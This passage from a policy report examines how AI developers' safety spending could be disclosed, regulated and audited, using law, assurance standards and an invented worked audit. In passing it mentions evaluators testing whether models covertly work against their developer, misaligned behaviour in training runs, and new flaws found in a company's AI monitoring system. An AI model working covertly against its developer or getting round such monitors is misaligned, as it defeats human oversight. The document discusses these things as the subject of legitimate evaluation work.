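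Most of the index measures what companies do and disclose, not the results they get. Only the "current harms" area, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade, focuses on demonstrated outcomes. It includes scores on four sets of safety benchmarks, which would need the check for capability that Ren and colleagues devised. It also covers practices such as watermarking and military use. The existential safety area counts published research and support for outside researchers, which is closer to measuring effort.

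A company can raise some of its scores fairly easily. One indicator is whether it answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reject that policy position. Mistral, which came last and did not answer the survey, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, so some of its practices will differ from those of companies that run their models themselves. Its objection is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain poor scores on safety benchmarks.

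The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The grades are therefore best read as informed opinions about documented practice, and a company with good safety work but poor documentation could get a lower grade than it deserves.

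| Evidence | What it says about effort | Role of luck | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own benchmark scores | Little if they track capability | Larger if it reports the best of many runs | Choice of tests and publication |
| Incident counts | Ambiguous, since safeguards lower them and monitoring raises them | Large when incidents are rare | Much of the detection and disclosure |
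| Independent tests | More, for the failures tested | Small with enough runs | Training for known tests |
| Safety cases | A fair amount, if the evidence is detailed | Mostly in whether missed failures occur | The argument and most of the evidence |
| AI Safety Index | Mostly documented practices | Some, through reviewers' judgement | Disclosure and survey answers |

### Four developers

Suppose four developers have equally capable models and use the same definition of dedicated safety research. An outside tester measures how often each developer's model takes a forbidden action.

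| | Safety share of R&D compute | Failures in the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12% | 2% |
| Birch | 12% | 20% |
| Cedar | 2% | 2% |
| Elm | 2% | 20% |

Alder looks best, but the figures don't show that its spending caused its good result. Its safety researchers may be studying something else while ordinary product training reduces the failures. Comparing the model before and after the safety work, on a test Alder has not seen, would help show whether that work reduced the failures.

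Birch may be wasting its money, or it may be working on problems the test doesn't cover, such as deception in much more capable models. It may also have increased its spending too recently to affect the current model. An observer should ask what the research was for and check whether the failure rate falls in later models. Cutting Birch's budget because of one poor result could end work whose value today's tests can't measure.

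Cedar may have found an efficient method or copied one. Anthropic has published the system its automated researchers used, so other companies can benefit from it without spending much. Cedar may also have trained its model for the test. If the result holds up on new tests, there is little reason to demand that Cedar spend more on this failure. Its low share of spending on safety is still a concern for failures that nobody can measure yet, and if every developer spent as small a share, there would be far fewer new methods to copy.

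An innocent explanation is least plausible for Elm. Its accounts may leave out safety work done by product teams, but if so, that work isn't preventing a failure that Alder and Cedar have mostly eliminated in equally capable models. Elm needs to fix that failure however it counts its spending.

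## What must developers disclose under present rules?

Comparing Alder with Elm requires each developer's safety share as well as a test result. Frontier developers must now publish information about risk by law, but neither the European Union's rules nor California's require them to disclose their safety share. New York's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, won't either. If a developer volunteers a figure, several laws, most of them much older, forbid false or misleading statements about it.

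### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, but developers can choose others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led the work on the code's safety chapter. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

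Measure 8.2 of the code comes closest to a rule about the share of resources that goes to safety. A developer's governing bodies must oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, information and compute, to the people responsible for systemic risk, in amounts "appropriate" for that risk. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The code sets no minimum, although Bengio had earlier called for a minimum of one third of R&D spending.

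Even if developers published the amounts, they would be a poor numerator for safety's share of resources. One of the responsible people is the risk's "owner", and the code suggests that this person also run the activity that creates the risk, for example as head of research. The owner's resources could therefore include all the compute for training the next model. Counting only the resources of the executive who supports and monitors risk management would avoid this problem, since that person must not also run research or products. But it would leave out any alignment researchers who report to the head of research.

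The code is more specific about tests. Before releasing a model, a developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report that describes, among other things, the resources its evaluation teams received. Those teams need adequate staff, engineering support and enough compute to run long tests, run them in parallel and repeat them. For the invented developer with 100 units of compute, this description would cover the 2 units used for risk evaluations but not the 3 units used for alignment and interpretability research. The description could also be entirely in words, because the code doesn't require developers to report chip-hours.

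The AI Office receives the full report, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office can also ask for records of key decisions about managing risk, which might well include a decision to reallocate chips. It could therefore learn much about how a developer divides its compute without the public learning anything.

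The drafters had a respectable reason not to set a fixed share of resources for safety. One of the code's recitals recognises developers that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means. A fixed share would have undermined that aim, for instance by penalising a company that switched to a cheaper and better classifier.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, security of model weights and internal governance. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The section does not require it to disclose how much staff time, money or compute it uses for any of this.

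New York's RAISE Act lists the same ten subjects, but the final text published by the New York State Senate requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles them. Most of the act's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

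The New York law uses compute only to decide which models it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record the assumptions behind that total. Developers so have a legal reason to total their training compute, but not to break it down by purpose.

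Both states also require developers to summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. These summaries would be a natural place to report how much agent labour goes to safety, but the laws don't require it, and the public wouldn't see it. New York exempts the summaries from its public records law, and California keeps them confidential. California also dropped a plan to make risk assessments for internal models public, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

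A developer could still make a safety share binding by writing it into its framework. California and New York both require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. If OpenAI had made its 2023 pledge in such a document, it could have withdrawn the pledge only in public, and breaking it could have led to a small penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $1 million every 16 minutes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that California legislators reduced the maximum there from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

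Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If a developer's framework stated what share of its resources goes to safety, an auditor would presumably have to check that figure. Otherwise, the developer could pass the audit without disclosing what it spends on safety.

New York could ask for more. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's new AI office. The Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It is unclear whether that wording would support a demand for compute figures. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law, and proposing a compute disclosure requirement there would be safer than relying on the current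 wording.

### The White House accord and California's auditor bills

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. A company could still break the law by falsely telling investors that it is following the accord.

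Two California bills from 2025 concern the people who would do such audits. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Neither version defined safety spending, so an enrolled auditor would still have needed a definition from elsewhere before checking the percentage a developer claimed to spend on safety.

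### When a false safety claim is already unlawful

California and New York prohibit frontier developers, publicly traded or not, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This would clearly cover a claim that "ten percent of our compute goes to preventing loss of control", but it might not cover "ten percent goes to safety", because a company could say that its figure included work on factual errors and bias. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Both states also exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that honestly uses a broad but defensible definition of safety is unlikely to be liable.

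Securities law is older and carries much larger penalties. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A speaker violates the rule only if they knew the statement was misleading or, in most courts, were reckless about it.

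In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break this rule, but a half-truth can. For example, the coffee company Keurig told investors that tests had shown its pods could be recycled, but not that two of the largest US recycling companies had serious doubts about recycling the pods and did not intend to accept them. Keurig paid $1.5 million in 2024 to settle with the SEC. A developer would take a similar risk if it published its safety share for one unusually good week and left out the much lower figure for the rest of the year.

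The SEC can act on misleading statements made outside a company's accounts. After a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the SEC sued Vale over its public assurances about dam safety, including those in its sustainability reports. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits, and Vale settled for $55.9 million. Claims that safety is part of all ordinary work can also create legal risk. In 2022 an investment adviser owned by BNY Mellon paid $1.5 million because it had implied that every investment in certain funds had passed a review of environmental and social quality, when many had not.

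For a listed company, the most useful rule is the SEC's January 2020 guidance on performance metrics. A company that uses a metric in the part of its filings where management discusses the results should define it, explain how it is calculated and say why it is useful to investors. If the company changes the method, it should explain the reasons and the effect. Suppose the invented developer reported 5 percent for research and evaluations one year, then added safeguards and monitoring and reported 8 percent the next. Under the guidance, it would have to disclose that the extra 3 points came from the new definition. That would solve much of the problem, but the guidance doesn't require a company to use the metric and doesn't cover blog posts.

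An unlisted developer makes no such filings, but Rule 10b-5 still applies when it sells shares to private investors. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed most purchases, when contract workers made them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. A private developer that raised money with an invented safety figure could face similar charges.

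Showing that investors cared may be the hardest part of any case about a safety share, since relabelling research doesn't change a company's profits. There is some evidence that they do care. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model and move staff to safety work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A lawyer for disappointed shareholders would certainly cite the rise, although one day's trading can't show that the announcement caused it.

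### What the FTC could do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which covers both listed and unlisted companies. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text.

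An accurate figure can still be deceptive. The FTC's guides to environmental advertising give the example of a rug labeled "50% more recycled content than before", whose recycled content had risen from 2 to 3 percent. The claim is true, but customers are likely to think the improvement is large. A developer would mislead people in much the same way if it announced that it had doubled its safety compute when the share had risen from 1 to 2 percent.

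The FTC would have to show that customers might choose a model because of the claim. That is plausible for a hospital or bank comparing suppliers, but less so if the figure appears only in testimony to legislators. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under this law alone, so it usually orders the company to stop.

The table applies these laws to the invented developer. That developer uses 3 percent of its compute for alignment and interpretability and 10 percent for all safety work, if shared training counts only for the extra compute that safety work adds to it.

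| Statement | What lies behind it | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| "We invest heavily in safety" | Almost anything | Usually too vague to be unlawful |
| "10 percent of our compute goes to safety" | The 10 percent figure, with the counting rule published | Lawful |
| The same | The 10 percent figure, with no counting rule published | Hard to challenge, though many readers will misunderstand it |
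| The same | No calculation | Unlawful if it matters to investors or customers |
| "10 percent goes to alignment research" | Only 3 percent does | Unlawful on the same condition |
| "10 percent will go to safety next year" | No intention of doing it | Can be fraud, whereas a sincere plan that fails usually isn't |

A company takes on more legal risk by giving a number than by saying that safety is its highest priority, so careful lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer statement. Laws against false statements can make published figures more accurate, but they also give companies a reason to publish fewer of them, which is an argument for requiring companies to disclose them.

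### Would the current proposals require a figure?

The Institute for Progress wants more openness about automated AI research. Fist and colleagues recommend disclosures in five areas: the science of AI progress, AI's ability to do research tasks, each company's progress in automating its research, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. Safety's share of resources isn't one of the five. It could fit under risk management, but a company could fully describe its practices there without reporting that share.

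They would have Congress legislate on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and model behaviour documents, and leave companies to share the rest voluntarily. This fits awkwardly with the institute's plan for governments to encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest research, because no company would have to disclose how it divided those resources beforehand.

Fist and colleagues also describe two bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use of models, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover internal models that show, without prompting, that they can greatly speed up AI research. Both would give the government more information about what a company's internal models can do, but as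 Fist and colleagues describe them, neither provision concerns how the company divides its compute.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York require. The reports would be due at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and the evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer. A report on a company's overall risk could sensibly include its safety resources, but neither account mentions such a requirement.

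Amodei went further on 30 November. Mathur reports that he called for laws requiring risk assessments before training or internal use, outside testing and audits, and evaluators with access like an employee's. The laws would also let regulators block models whose risks they found unacceptable. He also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by ABC News. That standard measures results, so a company could meet it with any level of spending. Neither article reports a proposal to make companies disclose what share of their resources goes to safety, although Anthropic has said the public should be able to follow compute allocation.

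One of his proposals would still force legislators to define capability research in law. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it for research aimed at improving future models. If an engineer used the new model in its first week to stop coding agents from forgetting their instructions, a regulator would have to decide whether such dual-use work was allowed. Enforcing the rule would also require a record of what each session with the model was for. A developer could calculate much of its safety share from those records.

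## What would an auditor need to check a safety claim?

A company's records of each model session's purpose are only as reliable as the people and systems that produce them, so someone outside the company has to check them. Accountants call this kind of check assurance. An independent practitioner compares a claim with published criteria and states a conclusion. Audits of financial statements have their own standards, but the general international standard for most other claims is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The board's newer standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The board didn't write either standard for AI safety, but ISAE 3000 is general enough to cover a claim about safety's share of resources.

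### What the assurance standards require

Under ISAE 3000, the criteria for a claim have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different practitioners who apply the criteria to the same facts would reach similar answers. "Ten percent of our compute went to safety" fails this test because one practitioner might count reliability training as safety and another might not. A practitioner can accept the job only if the criteria are suitable and the intended readers can see them. An accounting firm that follows the standard would have to refuse to certify a developer's percentage if the developer kept its counting rules secret.

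The practitioner then needs enough evidence of good enough quality. A supplier's invoice, for example, is usually better evidence than the company's own spreadsheet.

Under ISSA 5000, the practitioner decides which errors are material by setting a threshold for numerical disclosures and using judgement for descriptive ones. A threshold of one percentage point seems reasonable for a claim of 10 percent. Few readers would act differently if the true figure were 9.6 percent, but many would if it were 6 percent.

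Both standards allow two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and gives an opinion that the company prepared the figure according to its criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, mainly questioning staff and comparing the figure with others, and the practitioner states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. Limited assurance of a safety share might involve interviewing the head of research, comparing the figure with last year's and checking the arithmetic. A practitioner who did only this could easily miss a large coding project that the company had relabelled as alignment research. A press release could describe either level as "independently assured", so readers need to know which level the practitioner provided.

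### What can hardware and cloud records show?

A claim about safety's share of compute depends on four facts, and the evidence for them gets weaker down the table.

| Fact | Best evidence | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Bills, leases and electricity use | Cloud providers and utilities |
| Type of workload | Chip activity and network traffic | Cloud providers, in part |
| Project label | The company's job logs | Usually nobody |
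| Purpose | Approval records, code, measures of success, interviews | Usually nobody |

Research on verifying AI rules has mostly dealt with the first two. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the run, including its data and code, and an inspector would repeat short stretches of it to see whether they produce the saved weights. The inspector only needs a sample of chips. If an undeclared run used 1 percent of a developer's chips, the chance of finding at least one of them among 300 randomly chosen chips would be

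1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records on their largest AI customers and help to verify what those customers do. Gan's summary of the paper notes that a provider can tell whether a workload is training or inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference consists of many short requests whose volume rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of the training run attempting tasks, which is inference. A provider could therefore mistake part of the run for customer traffic.

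Neither method reveals much about purpose. Suppose a developer runs reinforcement learning twice, once to make a model express uncertainty and once to make it finish more programming tasks. Both runs could use the same chips for the same number of hours and produce similar network traffic. An auditor who repeated part of each run would learn what data and code it used, but not whether the company would have done the work anyway.

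*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, as well as chip features and monitoring devices. The methods that rely on people are the most promising for checking a project's purpose, since its engineers usually know why the company is paying for it.

### Auditing a claim of 10 percent

Suppose a developer says that 10 percent of its research compute went to safety last year. The auditor first defines the terms. Here, "safety" means dedicated safety research under the earlier draft definition, which requires a record naming the risk before work begins. "Research compute" means all the chip-hours the company used, except those used to serve customers, converted to one standard type of chip.

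Next, the auditor compares the company's bills with the logs of its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The bills show 110 million chip-hours. The logs show that customers used 50 million, research used 50 million and 8 million were idle, which leaves 2 million unexplained. If all of those went to capability research, the 5 million chip-hours labelled as safety would be 9.6 percent of research compute instead of 10. The auditor can report 9.6 percent as a lower limit even if the missing chip-hours are never explained.

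The logs list thousands of research projects. The auditor checks all the largest ones, because a mistake in any one of them could change the result, and draws a random sample from the rest, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. The sample includes projects without a safety label, in case the company missed some safety work.

The auditor then removes the company's label and the team's name from each sampled project. Two outside researchers independently classify the project using its proposal, code, results and measures of success. They will sometimes guess the company's label, but they can't copy it. A third reviewer settles any disagreement. The table shows the invented results.

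| Group of projects | Chip-hours | Projects checked | Judged to be safety | Estimated safety chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest labelled safety | 2 million | All | 85% of chip-hours | 1.7 million |
| Others labelled safety | 3 million | 150 | 120 projects | 2.4 million |
| Largest training runs, not labelled safety | 25 million | All | None | 0 |
| Others not labelled safety | 20 million | 300 | 6 projects | 0.4 million |
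| Total | 50 million | | | 4.5 million |

The best estimate is 4.5 million out of 50 million, or 9 percent. Only the two sampled groups have sampling error. For a group with H million chip-hours, a sample of n projects and a proportion p judged to be safety, the variance is H² p(1 − p)/n. Adding the two variances gives a 95 percent margin of about

1.96 × √(3² × 0.8 × 0.2/150 + 20² × 0.02 × 0.98/300) = 0.37 million chip-hours.

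The margin of sampling error is 0.7 percentage points, which gives a range of 8.3 to 9.7 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the projects without a safety label, because each one in the sample represents about 67,000 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for each labelled project. Doubling the sample of unlabelled projects would cut the margin to 0.6 points.

The auditor also measures how often the reviewers agree. Of the 450 randomly sampled projects, both reviewers called 110 safety and 300 something else, and they disagreed about 40. They therefore agreed on 91 percent. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the sampled projects clearly have nothing to do with safety. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If each reviewer had picked 130 safety projects at random, they would have agreed on 58.9 percent of the sample, so

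kappa = (0.911 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589) = 0.78.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.78 is fairly good. But the safety share still depends heavily on the 40 disputed projects. The third reviewer counted 16 of them as safety. The share would be 8.1 percent if none of the 40 counted and 11.1 percent if all of them did. This range is twice as wide as the one from sampling, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow it, though a clearer definition might.

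With a materiality threshold of one percentage point, the auditor could not give a clean opinion on the claim of 10 percent, because the true share could easily be as low as 8.3 percent. A corrected claim of 9 percent would probably pass. Sampling error alone, or counting every disputed project against the company, would leave the true share no more than one point below the claim, but the two together could put it lower.

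### Who checks developers now?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for audits of this kind. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checks, with deep and secure access to private information, of whether developers' safety and security claims are true and their practices meet relevant standards. A claim about safety's share of resources would fit that definition. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The audit of the 10 percent claim would be near the bottom of the scale, because it relies on the company's own logs and proposals. Several of the organisations behind the proposal, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, now assess developers themselves, which gives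 them relevant experience but also an interest in seeing more such work commissioned.

The closest thing to such audits in practice is embedded evaluation, in which outside experts work inside a company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The table lists the evaluators that the two companies have named since.

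| Developer | Evaluator | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards |
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
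| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. Six of its employees can use internal systems roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and a narrow task, and it needs permission to publish.

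OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December and gives Transluce access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

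None of the announced assessments is about budgets or how a developer divides its compute. METR could perhaps still examine compute allocation at Anthropic, since it isn't among the subjects CNA lists as off limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercially sensitive information about compute as an example of what Anthropic can't publish, which is part of its reason for letting evaluators see inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. But METR's November assessment was about the pace of Anthropic's research, not how much of that research was safety work.

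An auditor has less chance of checking a safety claim at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, objects that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. One such commitment is the 2023 pledge of 20 percent of compute, and an assessor with the compute records could settle much of the argument about it.

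The limits on talking to staff would also make it harder to check a project's purpose. Apollo's assessors may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless they involve the company first. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, although they can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. For example, if an engineer told them that a manager added the safety paragraph to a proposal after the project had started, they couldn't publish this important evidence without confirming it in one of those ways. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff may discuss why they are doing a project.

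### Trade secrets and independence

Developers worry that an audit would leak valuable information. Two companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Leaks are a real risk. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may work for several developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

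An audit of a safety share can publish much less than a risk assessment does. Readers need the percentages, the counting rules and the error range, and a company that wants to hide its total compute could publish an index that starts at 100 in the first year. Letting reviewers see the 300 projects without a safety label is harder, because those would include some of the company's best capability research. Reviewers could work on the company's premises and agree not to join a competitor for a time. METR already keeps its embedded team's work from its other staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Summaries written by the company would protect its secrets better but would be much weaker evidence, because the company would choose what to include.

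Redactions are less of a problem if readers know where they are. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An auditor checking a claim about safety's share of resources could do the same, and state whether any redaction affected the audit opinion.

The objection about independence is more serious at present. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but the joint business still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

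Nonprofits avoid some of this, but even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be agreeable if it wants to be invited back. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies have given it access and free tokens. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its embedded staff and decides on requests for more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give the company that much control.

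Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners. Financial auditors are a closer parallel, since the companies they audit pay them. US law limits the other services they may sell to those clients and requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to rotate, and a regulator inspects their work. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules yet. A public body could help by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the developer. An accounting firm could also lead the audit and hire AI researchers as experts, which would place the work under the accounting profession's existing ethics rules.

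### Cost and gaming

Cost is the weakest objection to an audit. If two reviewers each spent two hours per project on about 460 projects, the review would take about 1,840 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to people in the study of automated alignment researchers, it would cost about $276,000. The full audit might cost ten times as much, because someone has to reconcile the logs and the company's researchers have to answer questions. That would still be less than a tenth of a percent of what Anthropic spent on research, training and internal compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

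Skilled reviewers may be scarcer than money. Mother Jones reports that METR and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, with so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers. On a narrower task, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks.

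A company that knows the audit method can prepare for it, for example by writing a safety purpose into ordinary proposals or relabeling projects just before the year ends. Auditors can make this harder by drawing the sample after the year has closed, checking when each label last changed, and interviewing engineers without their managers present. A company that planned the deception and kept its documents consistent might still pass. But a larger exaggeration would involve more projects and require more employees to keep quiet, so the audit should be better at catching large exaggerations than small ones.

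### A specimen disclosure

The disclosure below uses the audited developer's corrected figure of 9 percent and further invented numbers for the rest of its safety work. It gives only limited assurance on shared training because the estimate compares a real training run with a hypothetical one.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Period and unit | One calendar year, in chip-hours converted to one standard chip |
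| Definition of dedicated safety research | A signed record named a specific AI risk before work began. Understanding or reducing that risk was the primary purpose, and the company would not otherwise have funded the project. The project met the five Frascati criteria. Training a more capable model does not count. |
| Total compute | 110 million: research 50 million, customers 50 million, idle 8 million, unexplained 2 million |
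| Dedicated safety research | 4.5 million, or 9.0% of research compute |
| Shared work | 6 million for training that serves usefulness and safety, or 12% of research compute. Safety added an estimated 1 million. The 9.0% excludes all of this. |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 1 million for customer traffic and 0.5 million for internal agents, also excluded from the 9.0% |
| Staff | 120 of 1,500 full-time equivalents in research, or 8%, worked on dedicated safety research |
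| Unmet requests | Safety teams asked for another 0.6 million chip-hours and did not receive them |
| Change from last year | Up from 8.0%. Routine classifier retraining no longer counts as research. Under the old rule, the share would have risen from 8.5% to 9.4%. |
| Uncertainty | 8.3% to 9.7% from sampling; 8.1% to 11.1% depending on how disputed projects count |
| Assurance | Reasonable assurance on total compute and dedicated research, limited assurance on the safety part of shared work, and none on staff, unmet requests or whether the research reduced risk |
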